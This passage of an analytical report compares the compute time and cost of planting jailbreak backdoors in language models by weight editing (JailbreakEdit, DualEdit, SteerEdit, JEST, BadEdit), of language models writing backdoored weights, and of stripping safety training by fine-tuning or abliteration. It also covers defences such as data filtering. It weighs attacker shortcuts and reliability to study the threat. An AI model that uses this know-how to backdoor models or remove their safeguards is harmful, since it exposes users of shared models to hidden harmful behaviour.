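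The larger version of JailbreakEdit targets four times as many agreeing openings as the smaller one. On Llama-2-7B, it succeeded on 69% to 75% of prompts, depending on the collection, compared with 61% to 64% for the smaller version. The simple ROME edit succeeded on 37% to 67%, and the simple MEMIT edit on 54% to 60%. The larger version beat both simple edits on every collection, but ROME beat the smaller version on one, by 67% to 61%.

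### What the 15.64 seconds measure

The 15.64 seconds are for the smaller version on a 7-billion-parameter model. For the larger version on a 13-billion-parameter model, Chen and colleagues write only that the attack finishes "within minutes". In an appendix, they report that they ran the attack five times on each model and that it averaged under two minutes in every case.

The main text and the appendix disagree about which processor made the edits. The main text reports 15.64 seconds on an Nvidia RTX 8000 with 48 gigabytes of memory. According to the appendix, the researchers calculated all the edits on an A800 with 80 gigabytes, a newer and faster card, and used the RTX 8000 to test the smaller models. The discrepancy hardly affects the price, because 0.004 GPU-hours on either card costs less than one cent at one to two dollars an hour. Even two minutes would cost only 3 to 7 cents. The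 discrepancy matters more for comparisons of speed, because the same edit would probably take longer on the older card.

Chen and colleagues argue that fine-tuning attacks need too much computing power for consumer graphics cards. But neither card they name is a consumer card, and they don't report how much memory their edit needs. The weights of a 7-billion-parameter model take 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so the edit might fit on a good consumer card, though the paper doesn't test this.

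The fastest version may also be the most likely to start refusing again partway through a reply. In one example from the appendix, the version with fewer target openings agrees to the request and then refuses to continue, while the version with twice as many complies throughout. That is only one example, and the smaller version did get direct compliance on most prompts. Still, an attacker who wants reliable answers would probably choose the larger version, and the paper doesn't give an exact time for it.

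### The comparison with poisoned feedback

Chen and colleagues contrast their edit with training-based attacks, which they say take "hours to weeks", but they did not measure this. They downloaded their main training-based baseline already trained. It was one of Rando and Tramèr's models with 10% of the labels poisoned, and Rando and Tramèr published no training time either. The earlier estimate for two of their training stages was a little over five GPU-hours, so "hours" is reasonable for that kind of attack, but neither paper contains a measurement that supports "weeks". Chen and colleagues did not compare their edit with LoRA fine-tuning, which can take minutes.

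The success rates are also hard to compare. The downloaded model complied with about 89% of harmful prompts when the trigger was present, well above JailbreakEdit's rate on the same base model. However, almost all of the downloaded model's replies were one sentence long.

| Attack on Llama-2-7B | Success with the trigger (%) | Replies longer than one sentence (%) | Replies longer than eight sentences (%) |
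|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned feedback | 89 to 90 | 0.4 | 0 |
| ROME, adapted | 37 to 67 | 100 | 75 |
| MEMIT, adapted | 54 to 60 | 99.7 | 73 |
| JailbreakEdit, larger version | 69 to 75 | 99.5 | 93 |

A one-sentence reply can count as direct compliance and still be useless. In Zhang and colleagues' stricter test, one of Rando and Tramèr's models succeeded on only 26.9% of prompts with the trigger. The 89% figure is therefore weak evidence of how much help the model gives.

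Length is also a poor measure of quality, because refusals can be long too. One of the five sample replies that Chen and colleagues print from the smaller version of JailbreakEdit is a refusal several sentences long, which would easily pass the length test. Ke and colleagues' results, described in the first section, also suggest this, since their harmful-content classifier labelled far fewer of JailbreakEdit's replies as harmful than their compliance classifier labelled as compliant.

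The poisoned-feedback model also refused less without the trigger, complying with 17% to 31% of harmful prompts, compared with 3% to 15% for the larger version of JailbreakEdit and 4% to 14% for the clean model. JailbreakEdit is better hidden by this measure. The researchers timed only one of the two attacks, and the attacks produced very different replies, so the comparison can't show how much time editing saves for a backdoor of a given quality.

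Chen and colleagues also tested AutoDAN, which searches for jailbreak prompts without changing the model's weights. It succeeded on 64% to 84% of prompts. The larger version of JailbreakEdit did slightly better on two prompt collections and clearly worse on the third.

### The statistics each attack needs

JailbreakEdit needs the statistics C for one layer. BadEdit changed three layers of GPT-J, so it needs C for each of the three. BadEdit calculates two updates for each layer, one for texts with the trigger and one for the same texts without it. Both updates use the same C, so the second adds no setup time.

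Li and colleagues used ready-made statistics for BadEdit. Chen and colleagues describe C as a constant estimated from the model's existing knowledge, but they don't state how much text they used, how long the estimate took, or whether someone else had already computed it. ROME and MEMIT normally use 100,000 samples of Wikipedia text. JailbreakEdit builds on ROME, so it may have used the same samples.

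The 15.64 seconds almost certainly exclude this step. With the usual 44 million tokens, Gupta and colleagues needed about 8 hours per layer for Llama-2-7B and 6 for GPT-J on an A6000, and a faster GPU would not cut that to seconds.

### How much text is enough

The formula uses the inverse of C, or of C plus the new keys. Because C is a sum over the keys in the sample, it has an inverse only if the sample contains enough independent keys. With keys of two numbers, a sample that contains only (1, 0) gives a C with rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), which has no inverse. Adding the key (0, 1) makes C the identity matrix, which has one. In general, the sample needs about as many independent keys as there are numbers in a key. For GPT-J, that is about 16,400 keys, far fewer than 44 million.

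Gupta and colleagues found that this minimum is too low in practice. With MEMIT on GPT-J, single edits made the new fact more probable than the old one only 51% of the time, about chance. With twice as many tokens, the rate was 100%. They recommend ten times the minimum to be safe, which is 0.37% of the usual sample for GPT-J and 0.25% for Llama-2-7B.

The test closest to JailbreakEdit used ROME's formula for single edits to Llama-2-7B. The table shows the results by sample size. The last column gives the share of related facts that the edit left unchanged.

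| Size of the sample | New fact more probable than the old one (%) | Related facts unchanged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical minimum | 51.2 | 50.2 |
| Twice the minimum | 99.8 | 49.5 |
| Ten times the minimum | 99.8 | 56.7 |
| The usual 44 million tokens | 99.5 | 59.0 |

A sample twice the minimum size was enough for the edits to succeed, but it protected related facts less well than the full sample did. Similar damage to related facts in a backdoored model might make it behave oddly without the trigger, so an attacker who wants the backdoor to stay hidden would have more reason to use a larger sample than one who only cares whether the trigger works.

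Nobody has reported testing the smaller sample on a backdoor. Facts differ from refusals, and Wikipedia text contains few conversations in which a model refuses a harmful request. Gupta and colleagues also did not measure the effect on the model's general abilities or test successive edits to the same model. BadEdit makes successive edits, applying its changes in small batches. The smaller sample is more likely to work for JailbreakEdit, which makes only one edit, but that is a guess.

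### Totals with the setup included

The table adds setup time to the published editing times, assuming that collection time falls in proportion to the number of tokens. The reduced sample would then take about 72 seconds for one layer of Llama-2-7B and 80 seconds for one layer of GPT-J, which fits Gupta and colleagues' description of a few minutes. The costs in brackets are based on a price of one to two dollars per GPU-hour.

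| Source of the statistics | JailbreakEdit on Llama-2-7B, one layer | BadEdit on GPT-J, three layers |
|---|---|---|
| Ready-made | 16 seconds (less than 1 cent) | 6.3 minutes (11 to 21 cents) |
| Reduced sample | 1.5 minutes (2 to 5 cents) | 10 minutes (17 to 35 cents) |
| Full sample | 8 hours ($8 to $16) | 18 hours ($18 to $36) |

The first row's totals leave out the time to download the statistics, and its JailbreakEdit total applies only if someone has already published them for the same model and layer. The second row's totals apply only if a reduced sample works for backdoors. The totals also combine times from different processors, since the setup figures come from an A6000 and BadEdit's editing time from an A100. None includes the time to load the model, choose settings or test the result.

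With the full sample, collecting statistics takes about 1,800 times as long as JailbreakEdit's reported edit. Zhang and colleagues' PJBACK fine-tuning run took a little under 13 minutes on A6000 hardware, the type of card Gupta and colleagues used. If the run used one card, JailbreakEdit is nearly 50 times as fast with ready-made statistics and about 9 times as fast with a reduced sample, but takes 38 times as long with the full one. These ratios are rough because the models may differ in size and the edit ran on a different card, but the source of the statistics clearly affects the total time more than the speed of the edit does.

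With the full setup included, BadEdit would also be slower than fine-tuning, reversing its published advantage. Full fine-tuning of GPT-J on 67,349 examples took 4.5 hours on an A100, while the edit with full statistics would take 18 hours, mostly on the slower A6000. With statistics from a reduced sample, BadEdit would still be about 26 times as fast as that fine-tuning run, mostly because of the difference in the amount of data (see the previous section).

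The statistics depend on the model and layer, not the trigger, so an attacker can compute them once and reuse them for several edits. With the full sample, JailbreakEdit would take less total time than separate PJBACK runs only after about 39 backdoors in the same layer of the same model. Few attackers would need that many different backdoors, but one who is still looking for good settings might easily make that many attempts. Each new attempt on the same layer would take only seconds, plus testing. Moving to another layer or model requires new statistics.

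An individual could afford even the most expensive total in the table. Including the setup raises the cost of JailbreakEdit from less than a cent to several dollars, and the eight hours of computation can run unattended overnight.

### Build times on newer processors

In more recent work on lifelong editing, which keeps correcting a model's facts over time, Eskandar, Sirera Perelló and colleagues (*LOKI*, 2026) estimated how long it takes to collect the usual statistics for Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 100,000 Wikipedia samples.

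| Part of the model | On an H200 | On an A100 |
|---|---|---|
| First layer | 13 minutes | 34 minutes |
| Last layer | 80 minutes | 3 hours |
| All 32 layers | about 25 hours | about 56 hours |

Later layers take longer because the text must first pass through every earlier layer. Setup for editing one layer therefore takes at most about 80 minutes on an H200 or 3 hours on an A100. Gupta and colleagues measured 8 hours for a slightly smaller model on an A6000. If their reduction also works for this model, one layer would take between 3 and 16 seconds on an H200, and loading the model could then take longer than collecting the statistics.

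The 56-hour total overstates the setup time for a typical edit. Eskandar and colleagues cite it for MEMIT and AlphaEdit, a later method that better protects old knowledge, but in their tests both methods edit only five layers of this model. Their running times imply about 2.3 hours of setup for those five layers on an H200 and about 5.3 hours on an A100. Someone would need the full 56 hours only to edit every layer or to search all of them for the best place to edit.

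Even for all 32 layers, much of the time is spent rereading the whole sample for each layer. On an H200, the estimated time per layer rises by about two minutes with each layer of depth, on top of about 11 minutes of work that doesn't depend on depth. If the program gathered the statistics for every layer in one pass, the total would be about 7 hours instead of 25, provided that the matrices fit in memory.

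*FisherEdit* (2026) reports that preparing AlphaEdit took 10.8 hours on one RTX 6000 Ada, a workstation card. The researchers then made 1,000 factual edits, which brought the total to 11.3 hours, so preparation took 95% of the time. The proportion would be even higher for a single backdoor, because the preparation would serve only one edit.

Their own method replaces the 100,000 Wikipedia samples with 1,000 questions from MMLU. It uses them to estimate how sensitive the model's output is to each weight, and avoids large changes to the sensitive ones. Preparation took 17.7 minutes, about 37 times faster than with the Wikipedia samples, but each batch of 100 edits took 9% longer. Peak memory was about 35 gigabytes for both methods, so the faster preparation did not make the job fit on a GPU with less memory.

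Eskandar and colleagues removed the sample altogether. Their method, LOKI, uses the weights themselves to determine which changes should disturb the model least. Each edit took an average of 17.6 seconds on an H200, compared with 20.2 for AlphaEdit without its setup. Including AlphaEdit's setup for five layers, spread over 600 edits, raised its average to about 34 seconds. On single factual edits to the Llama-3 model, LOKI's average score for accuracy and side effects was 0.99 out of 1, against 0.98 for MEMIT, so LOKI did at least as well on that test without the statistics.

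These methods suggest that the hours of setup come from older programs and are not a lasting obstacle to editing. But they were tested on factual corrections and knowledge questions, and neither has a published result for jailbreak backdoors. An attacker would have to adapt one and check whether the model still refused when the trigger was absent.

### Settings and testing

Besides the statistics, setup can include a search for settings, which Eskandar and colleagues ran before their main tests. On one set of questions, the settings they found for Llama-3 also worked for Mistral, but on a task with longer answers they searched separately for each model. JailbreakEdit probably needs some searching too, since its success rate depends on the number of target openings, and Chen and colleagues tried several numbers before the improvement levelled off. They don't report how long those trials took,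 or how many other settings they tried first.

Testing can easily take longer than the edit. Running all 1,174 prompts with and without the trigger requires 2,348 replies. At 300 tokens per reply and 30 tokens a second, generating them one at a time would take about 6.5 hours. Generating many at once would be considerably faster. An attacker could also test only 100 prompts, which would take about 33 minutes if run the same way, still more than a hundred times as long as the reported edit.

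## DualEdit and JEST: what a more reliable edit costs

On Llama-2-7B, the faster version of JailbreakEdit failed to get a direct answer to more than a third of harmful prompts, even with the trigger. DualEdit and JEST, two methods published at conferences in 2026, are designed to make editing more reliable. Speed is the main reason to edit a model instead of fine-tuning it, so it matters how much time the extra reliability takes.

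### Keeping the model from refusing later

*DualEdit* deals with models that agree to a harmful request and then start refusing again. The researchers tracked the probability of refusal words through each reply. With earlier edits, it often rose again between about the tenth and twenty-seventh tokens, after the agreeable opening. DualEdit still makes a single computed change to the weights, but that change is meant to make agreeing phrases more likely and refusing phrases less likely.

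These two aims can interfere with each other, so the method includes two refinements to balance them. Without the refinements, the average success rate with the trigger fell from 77% to 60%, about what JailbreakEdit averaged on the paper's three main models. Discouraging refusals therefore seems to add little unless the two aims are balanced.

The tests used harmful prompts from the same three collections as Chen and colleagues' tests of JailbreakEdit, and also measured success by direct compliance. The table shows the average result across the three collections, with each given equal weight.

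| Model | Clean, without trigger (%) | DualEdit, without trigger (%) | JailbreakEdit, with trigger (%) | DualEdit, with trigger (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 16 | 19 | 73 | 77 |
| Llama-2-7B | 12 | 9 | 59 | 79 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23 | 16 | 58 | 72 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22 | 17 | 63 | 78 |
| Llama-2-13B | 9 | 6 | 73 | 76 |

DualEdit beat JailbreakEdit by 14 to 20 percentage points on the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, but by only 3 or 4 on the smallest and largest models. The paper reports an average gain of about 10 points on the three main models over the best earlier edit for each model and prompt collection. It also claims that DualEdit had the highest success rate in every test, but in its own results for one collection with Llama-3.1-8B, the older MEMIT edit succeeded on 61% of prompts and DualEdit on 59%.

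The paper also reports how often the models returned to refusing.

| Model | JailbreakEdit, return to refusal (%) | DualEdit, return to refusal (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 31 | 41 |
| Llama-2-7B | 53 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41 | 29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56 | 37 |
| Llama-2-13B | 35 | 30 |

On the 3-billion-parameter model, DualEdit did worse than JailbreakEdit on all three collections. But JailbreakEdit also made that model comply with 29% of harmful prompts without the trigger, so its backdoor was easier to notice.

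It is unclear what this second measure counts. The paper defines it as the share of replies that begin with agreement and later refuse, but reports rates of 75% to 98% for clean models. Clean models usually refuse from the start, so the measure probably includes ordinary refusals too. On one collection, DualEdit's success rate on Llama-2-7B was 82% and its rate of return to refusal was 38%. Together these exceed 100%, so at least 19% of the replies counted as both, and some of the reported successes must contain refusal language.

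The effect on general ability varied by model. Across seven tests of knowledge, language and reasoning, the average score rose by 0.5 points on Llama-2-7B, fell by 1.9 on Llama-3.1-8B and fell by 3.0 on Qwen2.5-7B. The largest loss on any one test was 7.1 points, for the Qwen model on difficult science questions.

### The minute and what it may leave out

The only running time *DualEdit* reports is an average of one minute per edit. All the experiments ran on one 80 GB A100, so an edit costs 2 to 3 cents at one to two dollars per GPU-hour. JailbreakEdit's reported time is 15.64 seconds, about 44 seconds shorter. DualEdit's improvement of 14 to 20 percentage points therefore costs an attacker an extra 1 to 2 cents per edit.

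The comparison is rough because the two papers used different processors. DualEdit may also be no slower than JailbreakEdit's larger version, which has no exact published time.

DualEdit builds on ROME, so it needs the same kind of statistics as JailbreakEdit. Based on Eskandar and colleagues' A100 estimates for one layer, collecting them takes 34 to 180 times as long as DualEdit's one-minute edit, if that minute excludes the collection, as such figures usually do. DualEdit also has to find its representative phrases before the final calculation, and the paper doesn't say whether the minute includes that work.

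The search for settings may be fairly short, since the researchers used one set for three of the five models and changed a single value for the other two. But they don't report how many trials it took to find the first set.

### Results under a stricter judge

*Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors* (Yin, Han and colleagues, 2026) compares DualEdit and JailbreakEdit with fine-tuning and the paper's own method, SteerEdit. A language model with a scoring guide judges whether each reply refuses and whether it is specific and convincing. The table gives success rates with the trigger present on prompts from StrongREJECT, a collection that DualEdit's own tests did not use.

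| Model | Clean (%) | JailbreakEdit (%) | DualEdit (%) | Fine-tuning (%) | SteerEdit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.0 | 38.5 | 60.1 | 41.0 | 60.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.0 | 26.7 | 37.2 | 44.7 | 53.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.9 | 30.2 | 39.9 | 51.6 | 45.7 |

DualEdit was again more reliable than JailbreakEdit, but it failed on about 60% of prompts with the two newer models, where fine-tuning did better. These results come from a rival group, and different prompts account for part of the drop from DualEdit's original figures. Even on the three collections that both papers used, DualEdit's average success on Qwen2.5-7B fell from 72% in the original tests to about 44% under the stricter judge.

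For JailbreakEdit on Llama-2-7B, the new study's success rates on those three collections, with and without the trigger, match the DualEdit paper's to the last printed digit. Yin and colleagues probably copied them, which would mean that the stricter judge never scored those replies. The StrongREJECT results have no counterpart in the earlier paper.

The study also found much more damage from JailbreakEdit than Chen and colleagues did. Models edited with JailbreakEdit kept only about 70% of the clean models' scores, averaged over three tests of instruction-following, truthfulness and school mathematics. Instruction-following fell most. On Llama-3-8B, a judge preferred 33.2% of the clean model's replies to a reference model's, but only 10.5% of the edited model's. Chen and colleagues had measured knowledge with multiple-choice questions, which don't require a model to write a useful answer.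 After DualEdit, both Llama models kept 96% of their clean scores and Qwen kept 86%. Fine-tuned models kept between 81% and 92%.

SteerEdit kept at least 97% on all three models. When the trigger is present, it shifts the model's internal state from refusal towards compliance rather than making particular words more likely, and it limits the change to patterns of activity that ordinary prompts barely use. It requires a few hundred harmful prompts and 10,000 harmless ones, all publicly available. Yin and colleagues ran it on one 80-gigabyte A800 but give no running time. If the prompts average 100 tokens, processing them with an 8-billion-parameter model takes less than three minutes at the speed assumed in the first section, or about 13 minutes at the slower speed implied by Gupta and colleagues' measurements. The edit's remaining calculations would take additional time.

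Defences that don't change the model's weights also reduced the success rates. With prompt filters or an added safety reminder, DualEdit's rate on Llama-3-8B fell from 37.2% to between 8.9% and 11.8%, and SteerEdit's from 53.5% to between 10.6% and 14.5%. An attacker who sells or shares a model can't know whether its users will use these defences.

These figures don't show that editing is the best way to plant a backdoor in a few minutes. PJBACK's fine-tuning run took about 13 minutes and had a 98.6% success rate on Llama-3.1-8B, but with different prompts and a different judge. The fine-tuning in Yin and colleagues' study followed the older "sleeper agents" approach and did much worse, so the choice of training method matters a great deal. Yin and colleagues don't report how long their fine-tuning took, so we can't compare success rates for equal time.

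### JEST and the cost of more phrases

JailbreakEdit and DualEdit both tie the trigger to a set of phrases. In *Rejection-to-Acceptance Transition*, Yang, Cai and colleagues (2026) argue that the success of such edits depends heavily on the number of phrases, and that the attack requires more resources as that number grows. Their method, JEST, resembles SteerEdit in principle. It estimates which internal states accompany refusal and acceptance, then edits the model so that the trigger moves it from refusal to acceptance.

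According to its abstract, JEST outperforms existing editing methods on various models and datasets, but the abstract doesn't give success rates, running times or the names of the models. It also reports that the edited models are more vulnerable to direct prompt attacks. An attacker might welcome this vulnerability, but if it is also present without the trigger, it could make the backdoor easier to discover.

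The first half of the argument fits what Chen and colleagues found with the two versions of JailbreakEdit. But the larger version still cost very little. It has four times as many phrases, so if editing time grew in proportion to their number, it would take about 63 seconds and cost 2 to 3 cents.

DualEdit worked best with a moderate number of phrases, because a larger set pulled the edit in conflicting directions. A method that avoids phrases may therefore be useful for its reliability, but it can't save an attacker much money on the edit itself.

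### The models tested so far

The jailbreak edits with published figures cover a narrow range of models. DualEdit's five models have between 3 and 13 billion parameters and come from two families, Llama and Qwen. SteerEdit's three models come from the same two families and have 7 or 8 billion parameters. JailbreakEdit's tests add ChatGLM2 and Vicuna, which is a fine-tuned Llama. BadEdit was also tested on Falcon and the older GPT models, but mostly on tasks that required a fixed output.

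The newest of these models, Llama-3.2 and Qwen2.5, date from 2024. Zhang and colleagues' fine-tuning attack covered Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 and worked on a model with 70 billion parameters. An attacker therefore has much better evidence that fine-tuning will work on a recent or large model than that editing will.

The models named above for editing also have similar architectures, in which every token passes through the same feed-forward matrices. Many of the largest open-weight models use a mixture of experts, which divides a feed-forward layer into many parts and sends each token through only a few. An edit to one part would have no effect when the trigger was sent through others, so an attacker might have to edit several parts or find one that the trigger reliably uses. Either would add setup work, but these papers don't measure how much.

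### Weight changes written by a language model

An editing attack still requires someone to understand the method and run its code. *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, from November 2026, tested whether a general-purpose language model could make the edit from a plain-language request. The researchers gave the model a trained network's weights and a description of the behaviour they wanted, and it returned changed weights. The model had no examples from the task and could not run the network or compute gradients during the edit.

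Five language models tried this on three classifiers, networks that assign an input to one of a few categories. The backdoor had to make the classifier choose a particular category whenever the trigger was present. The last two columns describe the edits by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the only model that succeeded on all three classifiers.

| Classifier's task | Parameters | Editors that reached 100% success | Parameters changed | Accuracy before and after (%) |
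|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | about 235,000 | 5 of 5 | 6 | 95.0 and 95.0 |
| Small photographs | about 11 million | 4 of 5 | 83,407 | 92.0 and 90.5 |
| News topics | about 494 million | 1 of 5 | 119,300 | 94.8 and 94.5 |

On the news classifier, a small Qwen2.5 language model, the other four editors' backdoors worked on less than 4% of inputs with the trigger, hardly more than before the edit. Two of the four also cut the classifier's accuracy, to 81% and 76%. Small edits could also reduce accuracy. Among the editors that succeeded on the photographs, the one that changed the fewest parameters cut accuracy from 92% to 69%.

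The number of changed parameters is a poor measure of how much work an edit takes, because an editor may do a lot of work to find six of them. The researchers report no time, memory or price for the edits. They also lack complete records of the attempts, so they can't estimate how often a new request would succeed. If an editor succeeds once in ten requests, a working backdoor takes, on average, ten times as much work as a single request.

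Any saving in computation is small. Training a model of this size on all 120,000 news articles, at an assumed 60 tokens each, takes less than four minutes per pass at 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. The attacker might save more in skill, since they write a plain-language request instead of a training program, but the study did not compare people with and without this help.

These results concern small classifiers, and none of the backdoors was a jailbreak. Even the Qwen model only ranked four topic labels by probability, so the edit never had to overcome a refusal or sustain a harmful answer over several paragraphs. The researchers leave to future work both larger models and whether a language model could weaken another model's safety training in this way.

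## Removing safety training without a trigger: the cheaper alternative

Someone who wants a harmful model for private use has nobody to deceive, so they can simply remove the safety training. The price of removing it is therefore the right baseline for the cost of a backdoor. If a private user can get a model that hardly ever refuses for 50 cents, a one-cent backdoor adds almost nothing to what they can do.

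Such a person may not need to spend even 50 cents. Volkov (2024) noted in *Badllama 3* that most open-weight models of the time had no safety fine-tuning. Llama 3 70B did, but someone published a good version without the refusals within 20 days. Anyone who downloads a copy like that pays nothing for training.

### From $200 to less than $3

In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, an early example with a large model, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) spent less than $200 to rent one GPU and generate the training examples. They used LoRA and stored the original weights at lower precision to save memory. On their own set of 783 harmful requests, the original model refused 95% and the altered one 0.6%. The altered model's scores on two tests of general ability rose by one percentage point each, which is too little to show anything except that the training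 did no obvious damage.

A year later, Volkov removed the safety training from Llama 3 8B in 5 minutes on one A100, for less than $0.50, and from Llama 3 70B in 45 minutes, for less than $2.50. The paper also covers two newer techniques, representation fine-tuning and refusal orthogonalisation (often called abliteration), and gives best times of 1 minute for the smaller model and 30 minutes for the larger. It describes the newer techniques as three to five times faster, which fits the smaller model, but going from 45 minutes to 30 on the larger one is only a 1.5-fold gain.

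After the standard fine-tuning, the 8-billion-parameter model attempted 86% to 97% of harmful requests in every category except copyright, compared with 0% to 23% before. Volkov warns that these figures count attempts to answer and don't measure the quality of the answers. Volkov reports only that the answers look reasonably good to the naked eye, and leaves a proper comparison of quality to a later version of the paper. The removal also lowered scores on school mathematics by about 8 points for the smaller model and about 5 for the larger one, although these were shortened tests and the other scores moved less. The success rates for orthogonalisation come from models that other researchers had already altered, and Volkov's own runs supplied only the times.

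Volkov puts these results at the end of a steep decline, from hundreds of GPU-hours in 2022 to tens in 2023 and minutes in 2024. The 2022 figure is less reliable than it looks, because it comes from an instruction-tuning project that did not involve removing safety training. That project took 24 GPU-hours on a 7-billion-parameter model, which was then scaled up to estimate the time for 65 billion parameters. The series also holds a model's test score constant instead of its size, so it moves from a 65-billion-parameter model to an 8-billion-parameter one. The smaller model alone accounts for a factor of eight in the 2,400-fold drop from 200 GPU-hours to 5 minutes.

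More recent measurements are higher. *Token Buncher* (2025), a paper about a defence, reports 1.00 to 1.83 GPU-hours on H200 processors for attacks on two Qwen2.5 models and one Mistral model, each with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At one to two dollars an hour, that is $1 to $4. These attacks changed every weight, and half of them used reinforcement learning. Both take more computation than LoRA fine-tuning. The paper also lists five attacks from earlier studies, which took 0.38 to 0.43 GPU-hours with LoRA and 0.67 to 1.08 with full fine-tuning.

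| Source | Model size (billions of parameters) | Computing time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lermen and colleagues | 70 | One GPU, hours not given | Less than $200, with data |
| Volkov | 8 | 5 minutes | Less than $0.50 |
| Volkov | 70 | 45 minutes | Less than $2.50 |
| *Token Buncher*, its own attacks | 3 to 8 | 1.00 to 1.83 GPU-hours | $1 to $4 |
| *Token Buncher*, earlier LoRA attacks | not given | 0.38 to 0.43 GPU-hours | $0.40 to $0.90 |

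The last two prices are calculated at one to two dollars per GPU-hour. Volkov predicted that costs would fall by a further factor of two to ten after 2024. The table doesn't show that drop, but it doesn't refute the prediction either, because the 2025 researchers weren't trying to find the cheapest attack. Further drops hardly matter to an individual once an attack costs less than a cup of coffee.

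The reinforcement-learning attacks offer some evidence on quality, which Volkov did not measure. *Token Buncher* reports that the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy rose from 15% to between 63% and 65% on the paper's own benchmark of harmful tasks. Most of that rise is probably knowledge the model already had but had declined to give. The paper concludes that reinforcement-learning attacks preserve general ability better than ordinary harmful fine-tuning does.

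All these models are old by now. Zhang and colleagues' triggered fine-tuning, which took about 13 minutes, is the better guide to newer families such as Qwen3.5. A version that didn't need to preserve refusals should take no longer, so the trigger adds minutes of computing at most. Most of the extra work is designing the training so that the backdoor stays hidden and lasts.

### The price of the examples

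Part of the drop from $200 to $2.50 arises because the two figures include different things. Lermen and colleagues counted the cost of producing their data, while Volkov counted only GPU time and reused two private datasets from earlier work by the same group, with about 18,000 and 5,000 question-and-answer pairs. The smaller set came from Lermen and colleagues, who had decided not to publish it, so an outsider would have needed to find or make a substitute.

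In *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2023) used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-4 on 340 examples. The tuned model gave harmful answers to 95% of 59 test prompts, up from 7% before tuning. The researchers estimated that repeating the work would cost less than $245.

| Item | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the data | $180 | $180 |
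| Training | $63.18 | $2.10 |
| Share of the total spent on data | 74% | 99% |

The training price in the first column is a guess because OpenAI did not yet sell GPT-4 fine-tuning to the public. It assumes that GPT-4 costs 30 times as much as GPT-3.5. The data figure is also an estimate. Most of it, $135, pays for about eight hours of prompt writing at a student's wage of $17 an hour. The rest pays for a language model to draft the answers and for people to sort them.

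Writing all 598 prompts from scratch would have cost $135, making labour the largest expense. Zhan and colleagues spent far less because their student assistants wrote only 78 prompts, in about an hour, and the other 520 came from a public collection. Someone who reused the public prompts would save about $118, which brings the total for GPT-4 down to $125, split almost evenly between data and training.

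The experiment was part of a testing exercise with OpenAI, which afterwards began to filter some harmful prompts. When the researchers ran their method again, their training examples still passed the filter. A company can keep improving such a filter and can close an account, but neither is possible once someone has downloaded the weights.

### Ten hours to build, three minutes to undo

In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) safety-trained base models themselves, so they could report how long it took both to add the safety training and to remove it. The training took about ten hours on eight GPUs, or 80 GPU-hours, while the harmful fine-tuning that removed it took about three minutes.

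The 200-to-1 ratio in elapsed time needs correcting because the ten hours also taught the model to follow instructions in general, using 52,000 ordinary conversations alongside up to 7,774 safety examples. If every example takes the same time, safety training accounts for about 13% of the work, or 10 GPU-hours. The researchers don't report how many GPUs they used for the three-minute removal, which took 0.4 GPU-hours if they used eight and 0.05 if they used one. Safety training therefore took between 26 and 210 times as much computing as removing it.

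The table shows how completely the safety training was removed, measured by the share of replies to harmful prompts that a classifier judged harmful. The last column covers models trained on the full safety data and then fine-tuned on 100 harmful examples.

| Model | Never had safety data (%) | With safety data (%) | After harmful fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 63 | 3 | 64 |
| Llama-2-13B | 71 | 9 | 73 |
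| Gemma-2-2B | 70 | 21 | 86 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 61 | 8 | 90 |

Both Llama models ended up almost exactly as unsafe as they would have been without any safety training, and the Gemma models ended up worse. Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened safety. The smaller Llama model's rate rose from 3% to 32% after fine-tuning on a general instruction dataset, and to 30% after training to summarise chats. Choosing safety examples that were less similar to the later training data reduced the damage, but by about 10 percentage points at most.

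A commercial developer spends much more on safety than these researchers did. Volkov mentions that Meta employed hundreds of people to rate answers for its models. With their wages included, the ratio for a released model must be well above 210, but none of these papers gives a figure.

An attacker could also avoid safety training by starting from a base model and teaching it only to follow instructions. *Token Buncher* cites three projects that did this instruction training on models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, using 500 to 2,560 GPU-hours each. That is roughly 270 to 1,400 times the compute used by the paper's own attacks, which explains why an attacker would rather remove the safety training from a finished chat model. The comparison is a little unfair, since those projects used up to five million examples and were trying to build good assistants. Hsiung and colleagues produced a usable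 assistant in 80 GPU-hours.

### What defenders can add to the bill

Fine-tuning removes safety training so quickly because the model has little to relearn. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier finding that fine-tuning usually puts a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities and leaves them in place. A safety-trained model therefore still contains the knowledge needed to answer the requests it refuses. Defenders have responded in two ways. Tamper-resistant training alters the finished model so that harmful fine-tuning fails or ruins it. Filtering removes dangerous material from the pretraining data so that the model never learns it.

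Both defences can be judged by how much they add to the attacker's costs. Tamper-resistant training had a poor record up to 2025. O'Brien and colleagues report that attackers could consistently undo the existing methods within several hundred steps of fine-tuning, where a step is one update of the weights. At the speed of their own attacks, 300 steps take about one GPU-hour at most, so such a defence added a dollar or two. They left out TAR, one of the best-known methods, because it was expensive and delicate to run, and they cite other researchers who found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and damaged unrelated abilities.

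Filtering the training data worked much better. O'Brien and colleagues removed documents related to biological threats, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning them on scientific text about those subjects. The filtered models still resisted after 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, more than ten times what the tamper-resistant models in the comparison could withstand. They scored about as well as an unfiltered model on unrelated tests.

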